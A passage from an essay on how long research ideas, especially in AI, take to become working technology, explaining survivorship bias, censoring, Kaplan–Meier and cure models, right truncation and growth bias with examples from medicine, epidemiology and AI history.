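Redwine and Riddle did not study neural networks, which in 1985 would probably have belonged in phase 2 or 3. Parker and LeCun published their versions of backpropagation that year, and the *Nature* paper appeared a year later. Interest had fallen sharply after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple networks. By 1985, Rosenblatt's first learning networks were more than 25 years old. Neural networks had already taken longer than the slowest case in the study, so anyone using it to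 decide when to give up on an idea would have given up on them.

Ten years later, O'Keefe and Preece gave neural networks a modest place, suggesting that they were perhaps best seen as an alternative to statistical methods such as regression. They cited work on predicting bank failures, a problem on which rule-based programs had given very mixed results. They were more impressed by *inductive logic programming*, a method now little known outside the field, which learns rules from examples, because experts could understand the rules it produced. It had already had successes in drug design and the prediction of protein structure, and they credited one such program with a scientific discovery.

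The verdicts at four census dates, with useful software as the goal, would look something like this:

| Census date | Expert systems | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | In use at a few companies, with high expectations | Apparently a dead end, with a few researchers still at work |
| Mid-1990s | Useful for certain tasks, but a disappointment | A specialised alternative to statistics |
| 2012 | Part of ordinary business software, seldom called AI | Record results in image recognition |
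| 2026 | Still in use as rule engines | In mass use |

If the goal were general intelligence, the 1985 entries for both expert systems and neural networks would be less favorable, and the later verdicts would also differ. In 2012, few people would have called either a proven route. In 2026, people still disagree about whether neural networks will get there without some further idea, and hardly anyone expects hand-written rules to get there alone.

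Even that last judgement could change. The main obstacle was the work of writing and maintaining rules, and language models can now draft rules from documents. If they become reliable enough at this, the dead end may turn out to be writing rules by hand rather than rule-based systems in general.

### Counting failures

An idea can therefore be called a dead end only as of a particular date, and changing that date can change both the failure rate and the average lag. Suppose a list contains only expert systems and neural networks, and success means regular commercial use. In 1985, expert systems have succeeded, with a lag of 15 years, and neural networks appear to have failed. By 1996, neural networks have also succeeded, with a lag of 26 years from Linnainmaa's thesis to the bank cheque readers. The failure rate has dropped from 50% to zero, and the average lag of the successes has risen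 from 15 years to 20.5.

The 1985 forecaster would have been too pessimistic about whether ideas succeed and too optimistic about how long they take. Both errors come from treating an unfinished case as a failure. Recording neural networks as "not mature after 15 years" would have been more accurate. That record would remain true of 1985 whatever happened later, and statisticians can use it without guessing the outcome.

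Success can also be temporary. All the systems in Gill's sample were in a catalogue of commercial applications in 1987, and five years later about two thirds were no longer thriving. They still count under the usual definition of a lag because they reached commercial use. A forecaster who cares about lasting use needs a later endpoint, such as ten years of continuous service, and will get longer lags and more failures.

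The number of failures also depends on how finely someone divides the ideas. Neural networks recovered, but Rosenblatt's on-off units did not become the standard way to build them. Expert systems lasted in some form, but RFT's circuit-design rules did not. A list of specific techniques will therefore contain many more dead ends than a list of the broad fields they came from. To estimate the chance that a specific technique in a recent paper will succeed, a forecaster should use a list of specific techniques, most of which will be much less famous than backpropagation.

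## What happens to the lag when failures are counted?

A list that includes failures gives a forecaster both the chance that an idea ever becomes mature technology and the lag if it does. A list of successes gives only the lag. An idea had to work to get on Wissner-Gross's list, so the list has a success rate of 100% whatever the real rate was.

A study with survivorship bias can still measure the average lag of successful ideas correctly. Suppose researchers publish 100 ideas, of which 20 mature after exactly 18 years and 80 never do. Someone who studies only the 20 successes will correctly find that successful ideas take 18 years on average. But a forecaster who applies that figure to a new idea makes a mistake, because nobody knows yet whether the idea will succeed. The forecast should be that the idea will probably never mature, but that if it does, it will take 18 years.

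No single average can express that forecast. The mean lag over all 100 ideas isn't a finite number, because 80 of them never mature. There is no median lag either, because when the ideas are ranked from fastest to slowest, the middle one never matures. This happens whenever fewer than half of a set of ideas mature.

Ideas that succeed slowly are a separate problem. Leaving them out makes the estimated average lag too short, but in an early count they look just like dead ends, as neural networks did in 1985.

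### Ideas whose outcome is still unknown

A *forward cohort* is a set of ideas that researchers list while the ideas are new and then track, including the ones that fail. Some ideas in the cohort will still have unknown outcomes on the census date, which statisticians call *censoring*.

In an invented cohort of ten ideas, three matured, at ages 5, 10 and 15. The other seven have not matured. Three of those are still fairly young, at 6, 12 and 18 years old, and the other four are 30.

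Averaging the three successes gives a lag of 10 years but ignores the other seven ideas. Counting all seven as failures gives a success rate of 30%, but one of them is only six years old, and two of the three successes had not matured by that age either.

The standard remedy is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It includes each idea for as long as it was observed. At each age when an idea matured, the statistician takes all the ideas that were still waiting and under observation just before that age, and calculates the share that did not mature then. Multiplying these shares up to a given age gives the estimated fraction of all ideas still waiting at that age.

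| Age in years | Waiting and under observation | Matured at this age | Share still waiting | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.66 |

Only eight ideas are left at age 10, because one matured at 5 and the six-year-old idea has no record beyond age 6. An estimated 34% of ideas mature by age 15, and the estimate stays at 34% up to age 30. This is slightly higher than the crude 30% because the young ideas drop out of the count when their records end instead of counting as failures. The fraction still waiting never falls to half, so this cohort has no median lag, even though the median for its three successes is 10 years.

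The method assumes that ideas with short records have the same prospects as the rest. That would be wrong if newer ideas mature faster than old ones did, for example because computing is cheaper, or if people tend to stop tracking an idea when it starts to look hopeless.

### Dead or just slow?

The Kaplan–Meier estimate doesn't go beyond the oldest idea in the cohort. The four 30-year-old ideas could all mature next year. To say anything about that, a statistician needs a model. A common choice is a *cure model*, so called because doctors use it for diseases in which some patients never relapse. It assumes that a fraction *p* of ideas will mature eventually and the rest never will:

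fraction still waiting at age *t* = (1 − *p*) + *p* × (fraction of eventual successes still waiting at age *t*)

The simplest version assumes *exponential* lags for the eventual successes, meaning each one's chance of maturing is the same every year until it matures.

Two very different versions of this model fit the ten ideas about equally well. In one, 40% of ideas succeed, with an average lag of 12 years. In the other, every idea succeeds, with an average lag of 62 years. The probability of getting exactly this cohort is the same under both to within 2%. Both also imply that 37% or 38% of ideas mature by age 30, close to the Kaplan–Meier figure. By age 100, the first version implies 40% and the second 80%.

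So the same record is consistent with most ideas being dead ends and with most ideas just being slow. Adding more ideas to the cohort would help somewhat in telling these apart, but following the old ones for longer would help more. The difference matters less for a ten-year forecast, since a new idea would have a 23% chance of maturing within ten years if most ideas are dead ends and a 15% chance if they are all just slow.

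### Medicine, looking forwards and backwards

Medicine has real data of this sort, and one group of researchers collected it in both directions.

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), started from the promises. They searched six leading journals from 1979 to 1983, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, and found 101 papers that clearly claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. Then they looked up what had become of each one by October 2002:

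| Endpoint | Papers that reached it, of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive clinical use | 1 |

The choice of endpoint therefore affects the success rate as well as the lag. The same cohort has a success rate of 27% under one endpoint and 1% under another. The licensing rate is also uncertain because there were so few successes. A result of 5 out of 101 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

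In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two other colleagues started from successes. *The Long and Winding Road(map)*, a 2008 blog post, explains that they chose 32 treatments, each with a study published between 1990 and 2004 that claimed a benefit and had at least 1,000 citations. They then traced each treatment back to its first description or patent. David Gorski's *The life cycle of translational research*, on Science-Based Medicine, quotes a median lag of 24 years from first description to the highly cited study, with the middle half of the lags between 14 and 44 years. When the researchers back-dated each treatment to the first drug of its broader class, the median rose to 27 years.

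Even in this list of successes, later research contradicted some of the highly cited claims, such as the one that vitamin E prevents heart disease, and found smaller effects for others. The treatments in these two groups had a median lag of 44 years, against about 17 for the ones that held up. The researchers noted that substances like vitamin E had been available for decades before anyone made large claims for them. Citation counts measure fame, so a forecaster who wants the lag to a working treatment should prefer the 17-year figure. According to the blog post, the sample also left out bone marrow transplants and the important antibody drugs for cancer.

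People sometimes combine results from the two studies. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* (Weber, 2013) states that only 25% of promising papers had led to a clinical trial after 20 years, and that translation takes a median of 24 years when it occurs. The 25% comes from the study of 101 papers, and the 24 years comes from the study of 32 famous treatments. The 101 papers could not have produced a median of 24 years, because the oldest was not quite 24 years old when the researchers stopped counting.

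In a larger study, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024), Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method. They collected 367 treatments for 54 diseases from systematic reviews and looked up the dates of each treatment's first animal study, first human study and approval, where these existed. Of the 281 treatments whose first animal experiment was more than ten years old, half had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval.

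Among the 14 approved treatments, the median lag from first animal study to approval was 10 years, with a confidence interval that starts at four years and has no upper limit. Ineichen and colleagues could not estimate a median lag for all 367 treatments, even to the first human study, because fewer than half had reached one.

The 10 years in the study's abstract describes only the treatments that were approved, roughly one in twenty. The rest have no approval date. The abstract leaves out this qualification, so readers could easily take 10 years as the time a new treatment takes.

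| Study | How treatments got into the sample | Success rate | Median lag of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2003 | Promising claim in a leading journal | 5% licensed after about 20 years | Too few to say much |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2008 | Famous study claiming a benefit | 100% by construction | 24 years, or about 17 without the refuted claims |
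| Ineichen and colleagues, 2024 | Covered by a review of animal-to-human research | 5% approved, of those over ten years old | 10 years |

The 2024 success rate may be too high because people may be more likely to review a field where something has already worked, which Ineichen and colleagues call their most important limitation. The rate also varied by disease, from 0% for mental health disorders to 20% for cancer, though those groups had only 16 and 15 treatments. It was 1% among the 166 treatments for heart and circulatory conditions, including stroke. For 49 treatments, the first animal experiment came after the first human trial, so the lag from animal experiment to human trial would be negative.

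The 5% figure is not suitable for a forecast about AI, because a drug has to be safe in a body that nobody fully understands and a regulator has to approve it, while a machine learning method can go into a product soon after someone shows that it works. The low rates in medicine may not even come from slow uptake of good ideas. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis (2004) suggests that many of the promises were premature because they relied on an oversimplified biology of most common diseases.

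Evidence from stroke research gives little support for rating an idea's chances above average because experts favour it early on. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals, in which the treatments that went on to human trials had worked no better in animals than the rest.

Industry involvement was the one strong predictor of clinical testing among the 101 papers. When an author worked for a company, testing came about eight times as fast. Companies may have chosen better ideas, but if their involvement itself made the difference, an AI method from a large company's own laboratory may have a better chance than one from a student's thesis.

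### Why failures leave few records

The sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how new products and practices spread, criticized his own field for a *pro-innovation bias* in the 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*. Most researchers assumed that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and without altering it, so they paid little attention to rejection.

Rogers gave several reasons why research on innovations favours the successful ones. Organisations that promote innovations paid for much of the research. One of the field's founding studies, from 1943, was about hybrid corn, which was profitable for every farmer in the sample. The reason that matters most for lags is that an innovation people take up leaves a curve of adoptions that a researcher can reconstruct afterwards, while one they ignore leaves little to reconstruct. Scientists seldom formally reject failed ideas either.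 Ioannidis thinks that open refutation may be less common than "gradual fossilization", in which a small circle keeps working on a topic and outsiders lose interest even in contradicting it.

Rogers also noticed that researchers who are free to choose tend to pick innovations that are spreading fast. Such a sample underestimates the lag even among successful innovations. Histories of AI may have the same bias, or they may overestimate the lag because stories of decades of neglect, such as backpropagation's, are appealing. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is bigger.

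One of his remedies was to study innovations while they are still spreading, as a forward cohort does. When he tried this, the agency promoting the innovation used his early results to change its campaign, which altered the process he was studying. A well-known list of promising AI ideas could have a similar effect by attracting money to the ideas on it.

Rogers also proposed studying failures alongside successes. His example of a failure was the seat belt, because only 20–25% of Americans used one and the figure had stopped rising. Soon afterwards states began to require people to wear seat belts, and about 90% of Americans in front seats now do. His example was therefore a censored case, in which wide adoption came after he had recorded the outcome.

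### Is there a forward cohort of AI ideas?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the lag that counts failures. Redwine and Riddle's 1985 list of software technologies included unfinished cases, but each was already prominent enough to have a case study.

Research on *sleeping beauties*, papers that other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly start to cite, looks more promising at first. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) looked for them in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, partly to find out how many had practical uses. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) then checked whether patents cite them. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke and colleagues (2015) found that the most extreme examples became important outside the field where they first appeared, as Linnainmaa's method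 did. They also noted that existing citation models can't predict late recognition.

But such a collection is another list of successes, this time measured by citations. It leaves out the papers that stayed ignored, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that an ignored paper will ever matter. Van Raan had found earlier that, among papers hardly anyone cited, later surges in citations were much rarer after longer periods of neglect. Similarly, among the 101 medical papers, a claim that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later.

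The other candidate is the *hype cycle*, a chart that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. It places new technologies on a curve from early excitement through disappointment to ordinary use. Gartner's analysts listed the technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, which is the main requirement for a forward cohort.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed old hype cycle charts. Of the technologies on the 1995 chart, object-oriented programming had become so common that people no longer noticed it, speech recognition had taken decades longer than expected to mature, and "emergent computing" had disappeared from view.

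The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the disappointment stage never recover. Neither figure is an overall success rate, because many technologies come into wide use without following the curve. Dahlen (2025), in a blog post on business strategy, reports that 31% of technologies at the peak of the hype reach mainstream use, after more than seven years on average, but a bare figure like that is a weak basis for a forecast.

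Even a careful count of Gartner's charts would date the start of the lag too late. A technology gets on the chart once people are talking about it, and speech recognition had been a serious research field for more than 20 years by 1995. Obscure ideas, which probably fail most often, never appear. A name can drop off because the technology failed, sellers renamed it, or it became too ordinary to mention. These reasons are hard to tell apart, as the case of expert systems shows.

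Someone could build a proper cohort by taking every new method proposed in papers at a 1990 machine learning conference and tracking whether and when each one reached the same endpoint, such as use in a product with a million customers. The hard part would be deciding whether a modern product uses an idea from 1990 or merely something like it. Until somebody does this, AI forecasters will have to guess the success rate.

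### One named idea, any idea or every idea

A guess can still show how counting failures would shift a forecast. Suppose each idea has a 20% chance of ever maturing, and the lags for those that do are exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 years.

A forecaster might ask how likely one named idea, such as LeCun's roadmap, is to mature within ten years. If the idea were sure to succeed, the probability would be 1 − *e*^(−10/20), or 39%. Multiplying by the 20% chance of success gives 8%. Leaving out the failures makes the forecast about five times too high.

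An idea that has waited a long time is more likely to be a dead end than a new one, so subtracting its age from the average lag makes it look misleadingly close to arrival. In this example, an idea that has not matured after 20 years has only an 8% chance of ever doing so, down from 20% when it was new, and about a 3% chance of maturing in the next ten years. The chance falls because good ideas mature and leave the waiting group, so dead ends make up more of what remains, even though no individual idea gets worse with age. This may partly explain why old medical claims so seldom reached patients.

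Now suppose the forecaster needs only one of ten new ideas to work, and each has a 92% chance of not arriving within ten years. If the ideas are independent, the chance that none arrives in that time is 0.92^10, or about 43%, so the chance that at least one arrives is about 57%. A single idea in this example has no median wait, because it will probably never mature, but the median wait for the first of the ten to arrive is about eight years. A forecaster who used the 20-year average lag to estimate that first arrival would be much too pessimistic.

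This forecast hardly depends on how finely someone divides the ideas. A hundred ideas with a 2% chance each give 55% instead of 56%, since two successes are still expected in the long run. The forecast depends mainly on how often successes occur, and a history of successes can contain decent evidence about that even if it leaves out every failure.

The technology might also need several ideas. If it needs three, and all three are certain to succeed, the average wait is 37 years. The first arrives after an average of 20/3 = 6.7 years, the next takes another 10 years on average, and the last another 20. If work on each idea can begin only when the one before it is mature, the average wait is 60 years. And if each idea has only a 20% chance of success, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one never arrives.

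| Chance of arrival within ten years | Every idea succeeds eventually | One idea in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One named idea | 39% | 8% |
| At least one of ten ideas | 99% | 56% |
| All of three ideas | 6% | 0.05% |

Much of the argument between Bouchard and Byrnes depends on which row applies. Bouchard's remarks about LeCun fit the top row. Byrnes's suggestion that the right idea might already be in some obscure paper is closer to the middle row, because it doesn't matter which paper it is. The view that AGI needs separate advances in memory, planning and learning from few examples fits the bottom row.

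AGI could also have several possible routes, each of which needs several ideas. Suppose there are ten routes of three ideas each, with no ideas in common. The chance that at least one route is complete within ten years is 47% if every idea is certain to succeed eventually, but 0.5% if each idea has only a 20% chance of succeeding. In such a forecast, the guess about failures matters far more than whether backpropagation is dated to 1970 or 1986.

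### Ideas that fail together

These calculations treat each idea as succeeding or failing independently, but real ideas share computers, data, funding and sometimes a mistaken assumption. For example, backpropagation and convolutional networks won image contests together, once graphics chips were fast enough.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole approach is sound. If it is, each of the ten ideas has a 40% chance of maturing; otherwise, none ever will. Each idea still has a 20% chance of maturing overall and an 8% chance of arriving within ten years. But the chance that at least one of the ten arrives within that time falls from 56% to 41%. If the ten always succeeded or failed together, and at the same time, that chance would be 8%, the same as for a single idea.

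Dependence can also work the other way, because ideas compete for money and researchers, and when one takes off, people abandon the rest. If no two of the ten could arrive in the same decade, the chance of at least one would be 79%. Rival ideas in AI draw on the same pool of people, but they also depend on the same hardware becoming available, and the shared hardware probably matters more.

Forecasters can also easily count one idea several times. Linnainmaa, Werbos, Parker and Rumelhart each came up with backpropagation, and a forecaster in 1985 who knew of all four might have counted four independent chances of success. The repeated discoveries made the method more likely to be noticed, as Merton would have said, but had no effect on whether it would work.

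Shared causes help when a technology needs every idea on a list. In the example with the doubtful approach, the probability that three needed ideas all eventually mature is 3.2% with shared causes, compared with 0.8% if the ideas are independent. If the three are certain to succeed but all need the same faster computer, they mature together, and the average wait falls from 37 years to 20.

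## Are lags getting shorter, or does it only look that way?

The calculations so far assume that an idea takes as long to mature now as it did forty years ago. Many people believe that AI now develops faster. A typical blog post, from the software company RapidCanvas, says that expert systems took 40 years to develop, machine learning algorithms took 20, the deep learning revolution took 10, and large language models took 3. If lags have shrunk like that, premise 3 of the lag argument is wrong, and the decades that backpropagation took to mature are a poor guide to how long the next idea will take.

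Recent examples of short lags are easy to find. Google released its language model BERT in October 2018 and was using it for search a year later, according to the *Timeline of AI and language models*. Asking a model to reason step by step was a prompting trick in 2022. OpenAI released the first models trained to reason this way in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 most new language models were trained this way. The transformer took five years to reach the public as ChatGPT.

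RapidCanvas's dates follow no fixed rule. Its count for language models starts in 2020, three years after the transformer, and its count for expert systems runs to the 1990s, although Digital was using XCON in 1980. But better dates wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that no lag can be longer than the time since the idea began. The post covers developments up to 2024, so these were the limits, counting from the start of each decade:

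| Technology | Start | Lag given, in years | Longest lag possible by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | 1950s | 40 | 74 |
| Machine learning algorithms | 1990s | 20 | 34 |
| Deep learning | 2010s | 10 | 14 |
| Large language models | 2020 | 3 | 4 |

The list could not have included a 20-year lag for an idea from 2020, so the lags had to fall steeply towards the bottom, whether or not anything had sped up.

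### Slow ideas are still missing

A sample of successful ideas leaves out recent ideas with long lags, because they haven't succeeded yet. Statisticians call this *right truncation*. An idea from 2016 can be on a 2026 list of successes only if its lag was ten years or less, while an idea from 1966 could have had a lag of up to 60 years.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for exponential lags. Suppose the ideas that eventually succeed have a true mean lag of μ years, and *c* years have passed since they were new. The fraction of them still waiting is *q* = *e*^(−*c*/μ). With exponential lags, an idea that has already waited *c* years has the same prospects as a new one, so the ideas still waiting will end up with an average lag of *c* + μ. Call the average lag of the ideas that have arrived *m*. The two groups together must average μ:

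μ = (1 − *q*) × *m* + *q* × (*c* + μ)

Solving for *m* gives the average that someone with a list of successes would see:

*m* = μ − *c*/(*e*^(*c*/μ) − 1)

If the true mean is 20 years for ideas of every period, a count in 2026 gives these results:

| Year of the ideas | Years since then | Share of eventual successes that have arrived | Mean lag of those that have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 60 | 95% | 16.9 years |
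| 1986 | 40 | 86% | 13.7 years |
| 2006 | 20 | 63% | 8.4 years |
| 2016 | 10 | 39% | 4.6 years |

The average lag seems to have fallen by almost three quarters in fifty years, although the actual lags have not changed. Adding ideas that were never deployed to this history would not affect the last column, because the list leaves them out.

The average lag for recent ideas is also very weak evidence of the true lag. If lags are exponentially distributed, the successes from 2016 would average 4.2 years if the true mean were 10 years, and 4.8 if it were 40. Whatever the true mean, that average can't exceed five years, half the time available, so a handful of recent successes can't distinguish a fast field from a slow one.

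Sorting the same history by year of arrival can reverse the trend. Suppose AI research began in 1956 and has produced the same number of ideas every year since. Successes that arrived in 1966 would have an average lag of 4.6 years, because no idea was then more than ten years old, while those that arrived in 2016 would average 16.9 years. Later arrivals have longer lags, as in Wissner-Gross's six cases.

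Medical statisticians faced right truncation during the AIDS epidemic. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, studied people who had caught the virus from blood transfusions to learn how long AIDS takes to develop after infection. Nobody knew how many people the transfusions had infected, and the only records were of those who had already become ill. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* uses one such data set, from the US Centers for Disease Control, with 295 patients diagnosed between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected in 1984 could be in it only if AIDS developed within about two years, although it usually takes around ten without treatment.

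The bias can be large even when the delays are short. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the time from COVID-19 infection to first symptoms, using cases from Wuhan up to 20 January 2020. Correcting for truncation raised the average by about a third, from 3.49 days to 4.69. This was close to the corrected average of 4.84 days from data up to 9 February, which included more than twice as many cases.

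### Repairing a list of successes

Lagakos and colleagues corrected for the missing cases by treating time as if it ran in reverse. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain that this amounts to using the Kaplan–Meier method backwards, starting from the longest delays. An invented list of 29 successful AI ideas, counted in 2026, is enough to show how it works:

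| Year of the ideas | Matured within 10 years | Took 10 to 20 years | Took 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2006 | 6 | 4 | Too early to know |
| 2016 | 9 | Too early to know | Too early to know |

A simple count finds that 20 of the 29 ideas, or 69%, matured within ten years. The corrected calculation uses only ideas that are old enough for each comparison:

1. Only the ideas from 1996 have had 30 years. Of those ten, eight matured within 20 years, a share of 8/10.
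2. The ideas from 1996 and 2006 have all had at least 20 years. Eighteen of them matured within 20 years, and 11 of those took ten years or less, a share of 11/18.
3. Multiplying the two shares gives 49%.

So only about half of the ideas that mature within 30 years do so within ten. The nine successes from 2016, which made the field look fast, don't affect this estimate. They would help only with finer estimates, such as how many of the ideas that mature within ten years take less than five.

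This method assumes that lags have stayed the same, so it isn't enough to tell whether they have changed. But the same table allows a rough check. Among ideas that matured within 20 years, those from 2006 were no faster than those from 1996. Six out of ten from 2006 took ten years or less, compared with five out of eight from 1996.

The method also can't recover what the list doesn't contain, and neither can any other. Seaman and colleagues point out that the share of cases with delays longer than the observation period could be almost anything. A smooth curve may fit the observed delays perfectly and still be badly wrong about the rest. In the invented list, ideas that take more than 30 years could be a small minority of all ideas or nearly all of them. The first step also relies on only the ten oldest ideas, and a real list of AI successes would have few that old.

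### A growing field looks faster than it is

Lags measured backward from this year's arrivals also look shorter when the number of ideas is growing. Suppose half of all ideas take 5 years and the other half take 25, so the true average is 15. The arrivals of 2026 are then the fast ideas from 2021 and the slow ideas from 2001. If researchers have the same number of ideas every year, the two groups are the same size and the average lag is 15 years. If the number of ideas grows by 5% a year, 2021 produced about 2.7 times as many as 2001. Most of the arrivals are then fast ideas, and the average lag across all arrivals falls to about 10.5 years.

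If lags are exponentially distributed with mean μ and the number of new ideas per year grows at rate *r*, the group of ideas from *t* years ago is smaller than today's by a factor of *e*^(−*rt*). Multiplying the exponential curve *e*^(−*t*/μ) by that factor gives another exponential curve, with mean μ/(1 + *r*μ). For a true mean of 20 years and growth of 5% a year, the observed mean is 20/(1 + 0.05 × 20), or 10 years.

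Epidemiologists found the same bias in contact tracing, which usually starts from a newly infected person and looks back for whoever infected them. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, show that the measured intervals between the two infections are too short while an epidemic is growing, because recently infected people outnumber those infected long ago. These intervals follow the same *e*^(−*rt*) weighting as the AI ideas.

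Park, Sun and colleagues (2020) call the two directions *forward* and *backward* in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*. A forward interval belongs to a group of cases that started at the same time, and a backward interval belongs to a group that ended at the same time. While case numbers grow exponentially, the mean backward interval is always shorter than the mean forward interval, even if the disease doesn't change. Earlier work on COVID-19 in China outside Hubei province had pooled intervals from different dates. Park and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that this work had underestimated the number of people each case infected at the start of the epidemic by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

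The bias reverses when the number of new AI ideas falls. If that number shrank by 2% a year, as might happen after a loss of funding, more of the technologies deployed in a given year would come from older ideas, because more ideas appeared in earlier years. The observed mean lag would then be 33 years instead of 20.

Steady growth doesn't create a downward trend. In a field that has long grown by 5% a year, for example, the technologies that arrive in each decade might have an average lag of 10 years. For the average to keep falling, growth has to speed up. If it rose to 15% a year, the average lag would eventually drop to 5 years. AI research has certainly grown. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports that researchers submitted at least one AI paper to the preprint server arXiv every day from 2014 to 2019, but on only 98 days in total from 1993 to 1999. Some of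 that increase comes from a change in where people publish, and the number of papers is a crude measure of the number of ideas.

Correcting the same average for both truncation and growth would correct the same bias twice. If the field has always grown at 5%, the average lag will be 10 years both for a list of every success so far and for each year's arrivals. Both averages leave out the slow ideas from the recent, productive years, and a full correction for truncation accounts for them. A checklist in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* recommends publishing the estimate with and without that correction, which would be a good habit for AI lags too.

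### Giving every idea the same amount of time

A forecaster can compare periods fairly by giving all ideas the same number of years to succeed. This means taking a forward cohort from each period and calculating the share deployed within, say, ten years. An idea from 1996 counts as a success only if it was deployed by 2006, and an idea from 2016 only if it was deployed by 2026. The older idea's extra 20 years then don't affect the comparison.

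If, as assumed earlier, one idea in five ever matures and successful ideas take 20 years on average, the ten-year share is 8% for every period. If the average lag fell to 10 years, the share would rise to 13%. It would also rise to 13% if the average lag stayed at 20 years but 32% of ideas succeeded instead of 20%. The test therefore can't distinguish shorter lags from a higher success rate, though the difference hardly matters for a ten-year forecast.

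The length of the window is a compromise. A ten-year window excludes ideas newer than 2016, such as the transformer. A five-year window includes ideas from 2021, but few ideas mature that soon. On the same assumptions, the five-year share is 4%, or 8% if successful ideas mature twice as fast. A study would need about 750 ideas from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The lists of ideas from different periods also have to be comparable. If researchers now publish many more minor variations, the share of ideas that reach deployment will fall even if good ideas are deployed as quickly as before. Including only famous recent ideas will instead inflate that share.

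Nobody seems to have run this test on AI. The closest thing is *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), which follows papers on topics such as fairness and privacy using survival analysis, the family of methods that includes Kaplan–Meier. On average, it took more than eight years for a patent to cite a paper, but only one year for someone to star or copy the code on GitHub, although the GitHub lag could exceed five years for papers on fairness and accountability. Both events are a long way from deployment. The study also compares topics, not periods, so it doesn't show whether lags have shortened.

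*The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* measures the time between new papers, the growth in the number of researchers and how often authors update their work, so it doesn't show whether lags are getting shorter. If twice as many people write papers, the time between papers halves, but each idea may take just as long as before to become a product.

### Reasons to think the pace has changed

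Lags may have shortened, but truncation and growth make a list of recent successes weak evidence of a speed-up. Showing one would require other evidence.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the industry has now done. In his view, if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power for a model the size of a human brain. This is a good reason to expect shorter lags for ideas that run on existing hardware. It applies less to ideas that need a different kind of chip, or years of further research before anyone knows what to scale.

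Alexander also expects that laboratories won't risk new paradigms while language models keep improving, so an idea published today could go years before a laboratory commits to it. The lag from that commitment to a working system would be short, but the lag from first publication might not be.

Capabilities have also improved faster. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This is strong evidence that progress can accelerate once an idea is in use. It doesn't show how long ideas go unused beforehand, because an old idea that someone finally tried could cause the same speedup.

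By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new ideas take ten to twenty years to reach really solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take much longer because of false starts or one very hard step. He thinks people make badly wrong predictions by jumping between this stage and later ones. His figure contradicts the recent examples less than it seems to, because BERT's one-year lag began when the model already worked, which is roughly where Brooks's ten to twenty years end.

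Very short lags from that point aren't new either. Digital was using XCON within about two years of McDermott's first visit. The organisations that deployed XCON and BERT already had a use for them, so neither system needed a new market or a regulator's approval.

Deployment is still slower where those are needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most coding assistants took one to four years from release to come into wide use among programmers. Medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. The report notes that experts disagree about whether such gaps will close quickly. These figures start from a finished product or a successful trial, so they cover only the last part of the lag from an idea. The difference between industries is also at least as large as any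 change over time that could be seen in them.

### Thirty-two open problems in six months

The clearest evidence of a sudden change of pace comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

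This count avoids the main fault of the lag lists because it includes unsolved problems. It is close to a fixed-window test, with a known number of problems and the same six months for each. The ranking could still be biased toward the present if papers stopped mentioning problems solved in the 1990s, since some of those would then be missing from the top 100. But a few missing problems could not explain why the recent pace is 16 times that of the best earlier year.

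An average of lags would have hidden the acceleration or even made it look like a slowdown. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so it was 167 years old when Alpöge proved it. When AI solves a backlog of old problems, the average time from statement to solution goes up. Similarly, if AI started using neglected ideas from old papers, the measured lags could get longer just as progress sped up.

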